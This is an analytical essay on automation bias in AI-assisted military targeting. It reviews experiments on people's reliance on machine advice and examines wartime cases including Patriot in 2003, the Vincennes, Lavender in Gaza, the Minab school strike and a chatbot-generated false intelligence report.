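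Developers often add explanations so that users can tell when a system is wrong. An image recognition system might show a heatmap, which colours the parts of the image that most influenced its answer. Romeo and Conti conclude that explanations often fail to reduce automation bias and can make it worse. In a study of 92 radiologists, heatmaps improved accuracy when the AI was right but encouraged over-diagnosis when it was wrong, although the differences between the groups were not significant overall. Other studies suggest that users take an explanation as a sign of competence, or find a complicated one too much effort to follow. A study of 220 psychiatrists choosing antidepressants found that very simple explanations can also mislead. Two decades earlier, Dzindolet and colleagues found that telling students why the soldier detector might make errors increased their reliance on it, even when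 that reliance was unwarranted.

Explanations can help if they make checking easier. In an experiment with 731 people solving mazes, explanations reduced over-reliance under some conditions. Romeo and Conti attribute this to explanations being more useful when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to use. A heatmap that highlights the grass beside a vehicle could alert an analyst that the model is relying on the background. But if the model labels a tractor as a tank, a heatmap centred on the tractor would show only which part of the image the model used, and an analyst could easily take it as confirmation that the vehicle is a tank.

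Making people think before they accept an answer has better support than explanations alone. In an experiment with 199 people, described by Romeo and Conti, Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of doing this. Some participants had to decide for themselves before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and others had to ask for it. Taken together, these methods reduced reliance on wrong suggestions more than simple explanations did, but participants liked them less and found them more demanding.

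Either order of judgement has drawbacks, however. In a study of doctors reading heart traces and scans, doctors diagnosed more accurately when they saw the AI's answer before judging, but its wrong answers also influenced them more. When doctors judged first, some stuck to their own opinion, while others became too trusting after the AI agreed with them. Asking an analyst to search each image before the software's boxes appear would keep the boxes from directing that search, but would also give up much of the time the software is meant to save.

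## Experiments on people advised by AI about targets

Researchers who study AI advice about targets usually ask people to judge an image, then show them the AI's answer and let them change their own. This makes the AI's influence easy to measure. But military reviewers usually see the AI's answer from the start, so the experiments may understate how much it influences them.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

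Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Sweden, Russia, China, Japan, South Korea and Australia. Participants judged from pictures whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using its wings, wing tips and tail. They began with five untimed practice rounds, with feedback after each. In the ten test rounds that followed, they had seven or ten seconds per picture, and part of the aircraft was obscured. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

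After answering, participants usually received a recommendation and could change their answer. The software chose at random whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had undergone extensive testing and training or was still in testing, and whether its recommendation was right, so the advice was wrong about half the time. These choices made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants got no advice and could not change their answer.

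Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall with people's background in it. People who know nothing about AI may distrust it, those who know a little may overestimate it, and those who know a lot should be aware of its limits. The researchers combined quiz questions, exposure to AI and practical experience into an index x, which runs from 0 to 1, and fitted a curve to the rounds with AI advice. With p for the probability of changing an answer,

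log(p / (1 − p)) = c + 1.29x − 1.55x²

where c collects other influences such as age and the difficulty of the round. The probability is 20 per cent at the lowest AI background, peaks at 25 per cent and falls to 16 per cent at the highest.

The 16 per cent figure is an extrapolation to an index of 1. The highest score in the summary table is 0.86, where the formula gives about 19 per cent, so the most knowledgeable participants relied on AI about as much as the least knowledgeable. The position of the peak is also uncertain. The formula puts it at 1.29 / (2 × 1.55), or about 0.42, but the raw averages peak at around 0.2. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, so the right-hand side of the curve depends on relatively few people.

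Half the AI's advice was right, so changing an answer to follow it isn't necessarily automation bias. The share of changes that corrected a mistake is more telling. Among people who did badly in practice, those with little background in AI corrected a mistake in about half of their changes and introduced one in the rest. For those with the most background, nearly 70 per cent of changes corrected a mistake. Knowing about AI may therefore affect when people follow its advice more than how often they do.

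People's confidence in their own ability also affected how often they switched. With AI advice, people who had got every practice round wrong changed their answer more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those with a perfect score. Describing the AI as extensively tested raised switching by less than two percentage points.

### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The paper gives several rates, which look contradictory until one checks what each is a share of:

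| What the rate measures | Civilians | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Changed answers, in the paper's summary tables | 23% | 14% |
| Changed answers, in its comparison of advisers | 11.6% | 6.5% |
| Changes to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of all easy rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Changes to the AI's wrong answer, as a share of easy rounds with wrong AI advice (model estimate) | 18.2% | 8.3% |

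The 9.0 and 18.2 per cent both measure how often civilians changed to a wrong answer after AI advice in easy rounds, where they could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. Civilians did this in 143 of 1,592 such rounds, and cadets in 20 of 516. Only about half of these rounds came with wrong advice, so leaving out the others roughly doubles both rates. The 18.2 per cent for civilians and 8.3 per cent for cadets come from a statistical model that also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, and AI background and attitudes. These two figures are the better guide to how people respond to an AI's mistake, although they still include rounds in which the participant had already chosen the wrong answer and so could not switch to it.

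The paper gives two pairs of overall switching rates and does not explain why one pair, 23 per cent for civilians and 14 per cent for cadets, is about twice the other. In both pairs, cadets changed their answers about 40 per cent less often than civilians.

The figures for rejecting right advice are less useful. Kahn and colleagues report this "algorithm aversion" in 45.1 per cent of the civilians' easy rounds with AI advice and 44.4 per cent of the cadets', and conclude that both groups were more likely to reject right advice than to follow wrong advice. But they count advice as followed only when someone changes their answer to match it, so a cadet who recognises the aircraft and then sees the AI agree is counted as rejecting right advice.

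The reported rejections seem to include rounds in which the cadets already agreed with the AI. The AI's advice should have been right in about 258 of their 516 rounds, so the 229 reported rejections would mean that they rejected right advice almost nine times in ten. If their first answers were right as often as in practice, they already agreed with the AI in about 199 of those rounds, which leaves about 30 real rejections. This estimate is rough because the test rounds had a time limit and the practice rounds did not, but the published percentages clearly do not measure how averse either group was to the AI's advice.

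Cadets also responded to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answer 8.5 per cent of the time when it was described as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was described as still in testing. Civilians hardly distinguished between the two (11.7 and 11.4 per cent). Kahn and colleagues interpret this as a sign that cadets place their trust more appropriately. The habit is sensible, but it could not make cadets more accurate here, because the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. A single sentence that gave no error rate nearly doubled their switching, so a supplier's vague assurance might have the same effect.

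### Did training make the difference?

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and exposure to AI protected the cadets, though they say they cannot prove it. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at identifying the aircraft. When practising without a time limit, the cadets were right 77 per cent of the time. The civilians as a group were right 52 per cent of the time, barely better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart loses almost nothing by adopting the AI's answer.

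The gap between the groups remains after the statistical model adjusts for practice scores. But five practice rounds with two possible answers are a crude test of skill, since a person who guesses every time has an even chance of getting at least three right. Adjusting for these scores therefore can't fully remove the effect of any difference in skill between the groups.

The cadets also resisted human advice. With an AI adviser, they changed their answer 6.5 per cent of the time, against 12.1 per cent for civilians. With a human analyst, they did so 6.1 per cent of the time, against 11.1 per cent. Greater skill, self-confidence or general military training could explain why they changed their answers less often with both advisers. Lessons about the limits of AI should have affected their response to AI advice more than to human advice.

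A participant's AI background also did not predict how often they followed wrong advice in the statistical model. The model would miss a curve that rises and then falls, but the earlier curve does not clearly favour the cadets either. Kahn and colleagues place the cadets further along it, towards appropriate reliance, because their average index was 0.41 and the civilians' was 0.25. But the fitted curve peaks at about 0.42, which would put the cadets where reliance on AI is highest. The raw averages peak at a lower index and fit the researchers' account better. The 2026 study also weighted the parts of the index differently, so neither comparison is exact.

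Chatbots became widespread in the three years between the surveys. Kahn and colleagues argue that this hardly matters, because recognising aircraft requires no knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. But they also say that exposure to AI tools since 2022 undoubtedly explains some of the cadets' higher AI scores. That exposure could have changed civilians too, and only a new survey of civilians could show in which direction. The civilians also came from nine countries, and the model does not adjust for nationality.

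The evidence for a gap is weaker than the paper's simplest test suggests. That test gives a probability below 0.001 that chance alone would produce such a difference, but it treats every round as independent even though each person contributed several. The statistical model accounts for this, and its result corresponds to a probability of about 0.01. The cadets' rate is also based on just 20 mistakes. A real difference is still likely, but the cadets' skill at the task explains it at least as well as their education in AI does.

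The 8.3 per cent also does not estimate how often officers would accept wrong labels from a real system. The advice in the experiment was wrong half the time, and no force should field software with that error rate. Participants could see in the easy rounds that some of the advice was wrong, which may have made them more wary, and the cadets were better placed to notice the errors.

### Simulated drone strikes

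People changed their minds much more often in a task where they could not check the answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) showed participants eight images for 650 milliseconds each, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say from memory which symbol it had carried. A robot gave its opinion, and participants answered again and then decided whether to fire a missile. The researchers reminded participants that mistakes could kill children. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants never learned which answers were right.

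The researchers ran the 12-round task with 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online. When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time in the laboratory and 67.3 per cent online. Their accuracy in those rounds fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent in the laboratory and from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent online. They almost never changed an answer when the robot agreed, so accuracy over all 12 rounds fell about half as much, by roughly nine percentage points in the laboratory and 12 online.

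A human appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 67.9 per cent of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed, and 65.1 per cent when a plain machine disagreed in text. Their opinion of the machine's competence mattered more, and those who thought the robot much better at the task than themselves reversed more often. On a five-point scale, participants rated the robot's ability at 3.8 on average and their own at 2.9. They were less likely to reverse when they had first identified the targets as civilians than as enemies, so disagreement prevented strikes more easily than it caused them.

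Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, because the advice was worthless. They add that participants might have realised this from how often the robot disagreed with them, but 12 rounds provide little evidence. If a participant is right 72 per cent of the time and a good robot 90 per cent, and their errors are independent, they will disagree in about 32 per cent of rounds, or about four out of 12. A random robot would disagree in about six, and few people would draw a conclusion from two extra disagreements.

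The experiments show that people will reverse a simulated decision to kill on the advice of a machine whose accuracy they know nothing about. The task tests memory, and the image on the screen contains no evidence of who is in it. Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real target identification. The closest military equivalent may be a reviewer who has to approve a label on a radar image they cannot read.

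The aircraft experiment can be roughly compared with the drone task by counting changed answers as a share of disagreements. The adviser in the aircraft experiment was right at random, so it should have contradicted participants in half the rounds. On that assumption, civilians changed their answer in 23 to 46 per cent of disagreements and cadets in 13 to 28 per cent, depending on which of the paper's two pairs of switching rates is correct. Both ranges are below the 58 and 67 per cent in the drone task. Being able to look at the evidence may have made people less willing to change their answers, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the civilians could hardly use that evidence.

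Cadets can be much easier to sway when a question has no factual answer. In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) had 62 US military cadets work with an adviser for three months in a simulated command centre. The adviser was a robot for 41 of them and a human for 21. The cadets then chose between five ways of dividing deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. When the adviser recommended the fewest total deaths, which meant sacrificing all the civilians, 30 of the 62 changed their answer. Twenty-eight of those 30 changed it again when the adviser then recommended protecting civilians.

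The robot and the human were about equally persuasive, at 49 and 48 per cent, though the groups were too small to rule out a moderate difference. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed their answer simply because the researchers asked again. The study suggests that an adviser could influence whether officers think an attack is justified, even if they identify the target correctly. It does not measure automation bias, because none of the five options was factually wrong.

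### Radiologists who gave an AI too little weight

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that professionals relied too little on AI. They asked 227 radiologists to read chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's probabilities for each abnormality and sometimes with the patient's clinical history. They compared the answers with the combined opinion of five chest specialists, because most of the conditions have no definitive test. By that standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists, although it was given only the X-ray.

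When the radiologists saw the AI's probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18 per cent, but their average accuracy did not improve. Seeing clinical history reduced their average error by 4 per cent, so they could make use of information that the AI lacked.

To measure how people combine the two sources, Agarwal and colleagues used this model:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from one's own evidence)

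In the researchers' model, b is the weight a person gives to the AI's evidence and d is the weight they give to their own judgement. The strength of the AI's evidence is how many times as likely its output is if the condition is present as if it is absent. A person who combines the evidence correctly has b and d both equal to 1. The researchers call it automation bias if b is larger than d, and automation neglect if b is smaller. In the version of the model that best fitted the data, d was close to 1 and b was smaller. Suppose, with invented figures, a radiologist puts the odds of a condition at 1 to 4, and the AI's output is 16 times as likely if the condition is present. The odds should become 16 to 4, a probability of 80 per cent. If b is 0.5 and d is 1, the radiologist multiplies the odds by only 4, the square root of 16, and arrives at 4 to 4, or 50 per cent.

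Agarwal and colleagues attribute the cases where AI advice made diagnoses worse to radiologists treating the AI's opinion as independent of their own, although both are based on the same X-ray. If a faint shadow misleads both, the AI's agreement adds little evidence, but the radiologist takes it as a second opinion. Giving the AI too little weight cannot explain the harm, because a radiologist who does only this moves in the right direction but not far enough, so any decision that changes would also have changed under correct reasoning. An analyst looking at a blurred outline that resembles a tank could likewise take a model's "tank" label as independent confirmation, when the label is based on the same pixels.

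The advice helped when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent and hurt when the AI was uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence better, most cases should go either to a radiologist without the AI's advice or to the AI alone. This conclusion depends on how harmful each kind of error is and how good the AI is, so it does not apply directly to military targets.

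### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict comes from differences in the accuracy of the advice. Suppose an analyst is right 75 per cent of the time alone and accepts the machine's answer in half of all disagreements. If the machine is right half the time, and its errors are independent of the analyst's, the analyst's accuracy drops to 62.5 per cent, which counts as over-reliance. If the machine is right 95 per cent of the time, the analyst's accuracy rises to 85 per cent, but always accepting the machine's answer would give 95, so the same habit counts as under-reliance. Holbrook and colleagues gave random advice, which could reveal too much trust but not too little, while Agarwal and colleagues used an AI that outperformed most of their participants.

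People can also give an AI too little weight overall and still follow some of its mistakes. Anyone who gives it any weight will follow its mistakes when their own evidence is weak. The mammography study in the previous section, in which accuracy was very low when the AI's suggestions were wrong, is therefore compatible with automation neglect.

The form of the answer also affects how much of the AI's influence an experiment can detect. The radiologists gave probabilities, so the researchers could see small movements towards the AI. In the aircraft task, a participant whose confidence fell from 90 to 60 per cent would keep the same answer, and the data would show no influence.

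The radiologists had professional skill, and sometimes had clinical notes that the AI lacked. They had no time limit and spent an average of 2.8 minutes on each patient, while participants in the aircraft task had seven or ten seconds to make their first identification. The radiologists also knew more about the AI advising them, because before starting they read about its past performance, saw 50 examples of its output and had to answer questions about it correctly. Only 16 per cent thought it was inaccurate, so most apparently gave it too little weight without distrusting it.

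Incentives also differed, but the evidence that they explain the conflict is weak. The cadets earned a small amount of course credit for finishing the survey, whether or not their answers were right. Most of the radiologists were paid per case, and Agarwal and colleagues offered some of them a chance to win $120 for accuracy, which made no significant difference. The risk of killing a busload of civilians is a much stronger incentive and might make an officer check more carefully, but a commander who wants a thousand targeting decisions an hour gives the officer a reason to check less.

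None of the experiments on targets tested whether people overlook something because the AI raises no alert. The researchers always pointed out the object to judge, and Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their design could not measure errors of omission. A more realistic test would have trained analysts search whole scenes, some with a model's help and some without, and would use a model that makes mistakes as rarely as those in service. The test would have to be large, because if 5 per cent of the model's labels are wrong, researchers need about 4,000 labelled detections to see how analysts respond to 200 mistakes.

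## Wartime errors and whether automation bias explains them

An investigation of a wartime error covers one crew and one outcome, so unlike an experiment, it can rarely prove that the crew would have decided correctly without the machine. It can still establish whether the machine gave wrong advice, whether a person accepted it, and whether contrary evidence was available. If all three are true, the case probably fits the definition of automation bias, which is unwarranted reliance on automated advice. A missing alert counts as advice because people rely on the absence of alerts too.

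### Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar, classifies them and guides interceptors towards them. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The system had classified both aircraft as enemy missiles.

Patriot can fire by itself unless a person stops it, or, in semi-automatic mode, it can rank the threats and leave the decision to fire to a person. Kahn and colleagues report that it was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and that a person confirmed the launch against a wrongly identified track.

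The British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado found that the aircraft's flight path matched Patriot's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Tornado also didn't answer the coded radio signal used to identify friendly aircraft, probably because its equipment had failed. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. The board concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But waiting is risky for people who think a missile is coming at them, and the information on the crew's console supported the system's classification.

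The best evidence against Patriot's missile label was how rare real missiles were. In a 2005 review of Patriot's performance, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of ballistic missiles during a month in which coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. If Patriot mistook one friendly sortie in 4,000 for a missile, a rate chosen only for illustration, it would produce about ten false missile labels alongside nine correct ones, so more than half would be wrong. A crew that considered only how rarely the system misread an aircraft would trust those labels far too much.

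Patriot operators showed what a researcher quoted by Kahn and colleagues calls "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation", but they had learned this trust from the army. According to Kahn and colleagues, official guidance from 2002 made the automatic mode the default, and critics said that training consisted of rote drills instead of practice in judgement. Patriot also had a reputation for success in the 1991 Gulf War, although outside analysts have since disputed how many missiles it hit. The Defense Science Board criticised Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software.

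### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The crew thought the airliner was an Iranian fighter descending towards them. Their ship carried Aegis, an automated air-defence system comparable to Patriot. Kahn and colleagues write that it correctly identified the plane as a civilian aircraft that was climbing.

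The navy's own investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's recorded data showed a climbing aircraft with a transponder signal of the kind that airliners send. Aegis displayed that data but did not identify the aircraft as an airliner. The large screens did not show altitude, so a sailor had to compare successive numbers on a small display to see whether the aircraft was climbing or descending. One operator also reported a military transponder signal, which may have come from another aircraft at the airport that Flight 655 had just left.

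The crew acted against correct data from the machine, the reverse of what happened with Patriot. It is less clear that this was algorithm aversion, because nothing suggests that they saw the altitude and chose not to believe it. They were fighting Iranian boats at the time and had intelligence warnings of an attack that weekend. An Iraqi jet had hit another US ship, the Stark, a year earlier. Fogarty's report suggested that stress and an unconscious distortion of data played a major role. The crew seem to have interpreted the display to fit what they expected, so confirmation bias is the better term.

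Kahn and colleagues attribute the case to the navy's preference for human decisions over automated ones. But the training manual they quote dates from 1991, so it can't have influenced the crew. The manual includes a warning that identification equipment may malfunction, but also an instruction to treat a contact that gives no correct response as an enemy when time is short. A crew that followed this instruction could also have shot down the Tornado without any automation bias.

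### Lavender in Gaza

Lavender, a system the Israeli military has used in Gaza, analyses data about people rather than recognising objects in images. It uses information such as whom they contact and which chat groups they belong to, and gives each person a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to belong to an armed group. The journalist Yuval Abraham described it in April 2024 in the Israeli–Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. His account relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

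According to these officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war. They said an officer often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike, mainly to check that the person was a man. Intelligence staff had checked a sample of the system's identifications by hand, so the army knew that roughly 10 per cent were wrong.

The Israeli military disputes this. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and called the system a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. Both accounts could be partly true, since a rule requiring an independent examination doesn't establish how long analysts spent on it. The opinion article *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* (Hehir, 2026) repeats the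 claim that operators in Gaza spent "mere seconds" on verification but offers no new evidence.

If the officers are right, people accepted a great deal of wrong advice. A 10 per cent error rate among 37,000 people means 3,700 errors, and checking that the target is a man would not catch a man wrongly flagged because of his phone contacts. Whether this is automation bias depends on whose decision one examines. The officers told Abraham that commanders had seen the error rate before they approved this way of working, so those commanders did not overestimate the machine. By the threshold rule for deciding when to flag a target, acting on a 90 per cent probability makes sense only if wrongly attacking someone is less than nine times as bad as letting a militant go. Anyone who rejects that ratio has a moral objection to the commanders' decision, which better information about the software's accuracy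 would not answer. An officer with 20 seconds and an order to check one thing had hardly any chance to find evidence that the machine was wrong.

### The school in Minab, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Iranian state media put the toll at 168 children and 14 adults. Livingstone writes in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (2026) that the school stood less than 100 yards from a Revolutionary Guards naval base. It had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

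Within days, people suspected that AI was involved. The Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic, and the press had recently reported that the US military used Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president. TRT World's *'One of the most devastating military errors'* reports the geographer Craig Jones's comment that nobody could rule out AI having failed to recognise the school as a school.

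The first findings attributed the strike to human error. In March, officials told the New York Times that officers at US Central Command, which runs operations in the region, had produced the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. Unnamed sources also told the Washington Post (2026) that the cause was probably an intelligence error on the target list. A week later, Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, cited former officials and others who blamed the analysts who compile such lists. He added that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, while the compound in Minab had probably been on a list for years. If so, a recognition model would have had little to do with choosing it.

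In September, a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times put some of the blame back on the use of AI. Unnamed officials directly involved in the Pentagon's inquiry described old intelligence, rushed planning, cuts to the staff who protect civilians, and overreliance on AI. The most important detail, relayed by Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, is that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to identify outdated or inconsistent intelligence, and that work on target lists had shrunk from hours to minutes.

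Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence of a fault in its software. According to a person familiar with the matter, the company added functions after the strike that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. If both accounts are accurate, the staff were probably relying on a check that Maven did not yet perform. This would be an error of omission, in which people took the lack of a warning to mean that the intelligence was sound.

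There was plenty of contrary evidence, but it may not have been where the reviewers were looking. NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School* describes commercial satellite images showing that the walls separating the school from the base were complete by 2017. An image from 2018 showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Some US analysts recorded the changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. An internet search might also have revealed the school, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

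NDTV also cites a New York Times report that officials chose targets from seven-year-old satellite pictures in which the school did not appear. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 image. The officials' pictures may have been less sharp or more than seven years old, or the people looking at them may not have recognised the playground in them.

The wrong label therefore came from a record that people had failed to update. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* notes that available reporting does not establish that an AI system chose the school. Outdated databases have caused such errors before without any AI. After US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the CIA director told Congress that the databases meant to prevent this lacked the embassy's current address. Haste alone could also have caused the error in Minab, because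 the US military hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Reliance on Maven may have removed a last chance to notice the error, but nobody outside the inquiry can say whether a reviewer without Maven would have caught it.

Albergotti also argued that AI probably would not have made this mistake. A later test casts some doubt on that. Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, gave models from eight developers satellite photographs of the site from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark military targets. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of trials, more often than any other model. The request implied that there were targets to find, and a loosely drawn box around the neighbouring base might also have covered the school. Albergotti had in mind an AI that could compare older images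 and search the internet, but the tested models had no older images and, as far as the article describes, no internet search. Anthropic called the results unacceptable and, according to NDTV's *AI Models Regularly Misidentify Civilians As Military Targets In Tests*, said that the test measured image recognition and not the model's part in any real operation. The test is a reason not to assume that a general-purpose model would have saved the school, though it is not evidence about what happened in February.

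### A false report about a Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in September, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. According to a summary in Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, armed personnel were preparing to board and military aircraft were already in the air when officials examined the report more closely. They found that an analyst at Special Operations Command had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

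Hindustan Times' *How AI 'almost started a war' between US and China* describes how the error spread. The analyst asked the chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and produced the wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to format this conclusion as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out.

The analyst seems to have made an error of commission. Checking the chatbot's answer against the manifest would have taken little effort, and acting on a wrong answer could have led to a clash with China. But CNN's sources did not disclose what the manifest intelligence contained, so it may not have plainly contradicted the chatbot.

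The officers who prepared the boarding, however, received what looked like an ordinary report from a colleague, and they discovered only later that AI had helped to write it. They could not have over-trusted a machine they didn't know was involved. They deferred to a familiar kind of document, and the second use of AI had put the claim in that form.

The account's only sources are four unnamed people. One of them called the report "entirely false", although CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying. Neither the Pentagon nor the Pacific branch of Special Operations Command, where the original intelligence came from, responded to CNN. It is also unclear what made someone check the report in time, which is important for judging whether the next false report would be caught.

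### Which cases fit the definition

| Case | Did a machine give wrong advice? | Did a person accept it? | Was contrary evidence at hand? | Automation bias? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | Yes | Yes, in some of the incidents | Little on the console, but real missiles were rare | Yes, mostly learned from training and doctrine |
| Vincennes | No, its data was correct | No, the crew went against it | Yes, in the ship's own data | No, the opposite error |
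| Lavender | About 10% of the time, by the officers' account | Yes, by the same account | Unknown, with little time to look | Disputed, and partly a deliberate policy |
| Minab | It apparently gave no warning about an old record | Apparently | Yes, but perhaps not on the reviewers' screens | Possibly, as an error of omission |
| Chinese ship | Yes | Yes, the analyst did | Not public | Probably for the analyst, not for those who planned the boarding |

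The evidence is best for the two oldest cases, where official inquiries published their findings. The 2026 cases and the critical account of Lavender depend on unnamed sources, who may have reasons to blame a machine, a supplier or a rival office.

None of the five cases is known to involve a model mislabeling an object in a photograph. Patriot comes closest because it classified radar tracks, but it used programmed criteria about speed and flight path. The cases support the claim that people in war accept wrong output from machines. They can't show how often this happens with recognition models, because the news doesn't report when a reviewer correctly rejects a false detection.

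### Why an image-recognition error rarely reaches the public record

Sometimes there may be no record that anyone used AI. Hehir, who campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, writes that the Pentagon, when asked about civilian deaths in reported AI-enabled strikes in Iraq in 2024, said it could not determine whether AI had been used. Without knowing that, the Pentagon can't tell whether the software made an error.

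Even where records exist, they can make a model's recognition error look like a human one. Suppose a model labels a tractor as a launcher and an analyst approves the label. The target list then shows a launcher identified by an analyst. Unless the system also stores the image and the model's version and score, an investigator reading the list later will attribute the error to the analyst.

The usual checks after a strike are also poor at finding such errors. Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that the first stages of a damage assessment establish basic facts, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged its intended target. A missile that destroys the tractor has hit its intended target. A third stage, in which analysts review all the satellite imagery and other intelligence, is more likely to reveal the mistake. Cohen's unnamed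 sources said that commanders had still not ordered this stage for Minab by early July, and that Central Command had restricted the interviews with those involved to a handful of officers. A US official, however, told CNN that the separate inquiry was meant to replace the third stage.

That inquiry sent its findings to Central Command in April. In October, The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported, again citing unnamed sources, that advisers to the defence secretary wanted to hold the report until after the elections on 3 November. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. It appears not to have released the report by late November. A bill in the House of Representatives would require the Pentagon to give the final report to a congressional committee within 30 days of completing it, but would not by itself make the report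 public.

Without such records, broad claims about the war cannot be checked. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the White House claimed that all of the more than 13,000 targets it had counted were legitimate, while critics blamed overreliance on AI for targeting errors and civilian deaths. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, reports that former officials believe the systems largely performed as programmed and the people behind them may be unable to keep up. That could be true even if the systems produced many wrong labels, because a model that labels a tractor as a launcher is also performing as programmed.

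Minab drew this much scrutiny because so many children died and fragments of the missile could be identified as American. A strike on one car on a country road would attract far less. The 2019 strike near Barisha is the closest known example of a Maven detection leading to disputed deaths, and the public knows of Maven's part in it from a reporter's book.

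## Whether a human reviewer removes the machine's errors

When critics point to a recognition model's errors, armed forces usually reply that a person approves every strike. Bloomberg's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* quotes an official's assurance that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". For this to make an unreliable model safe, four premises have to hold:

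1. The reviewer can tell right detections from wrong ones.
2. The reviewer judges independently of the machine.
3. The reviewer has enough time, and information that the machine lacks.
4. The reviewer is free to refuse.

The conclusion is that review removes the machine's errors before anyone acts on them. If the premises are only partly true, the reviewer removes some errors and lets others through. Even if all four are fully true, the conclusion holds only for false alarms, because the reviewer never sees the targets that the model missed. In September 2026, witnesses warned Congress that human approval may not be enough to ensure control (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

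### How many errors get through

In the earlier search for 50 tanks among 10,000 vehicles, the model flagged 45 tanks and 199 other vehicles. Suppose that a reviewer keeps 95 per cent of the right flags. The table shows what is left, depending on how many of the wrong flags the reviewer lets pass:

| Wrong flags passed | Tanks approved | Other vehicles approved | Share of approved targets that are wrong |
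|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 45 | 199 | 82% |
| 30% | 43 | 60 | 58% |
| 10% | 43 | 20 | 32% |
| 1% | 43 | 2 | 4% |

If a reviewer rejects 90 per cent of the wrong flags, almost a third of the approved targets are still wrong. The reviewer also rejects about two real tanks, which lowers overall recall from 90 per cent to about 86 per cent.

The share of approved targets that are wrong depends as much on the model's precision as on the reviewer. In the narrower search, guided by other intelligence, the model flagged 45 tanks and only 3 other vehicles, so the same reviewer would leave fewer than 1 per cent of approved targets wrong. A unit that finds its reviewers reliable in narrow searches has therefore learned little about how safe they would make wider ones.

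### Errors that people rarely see

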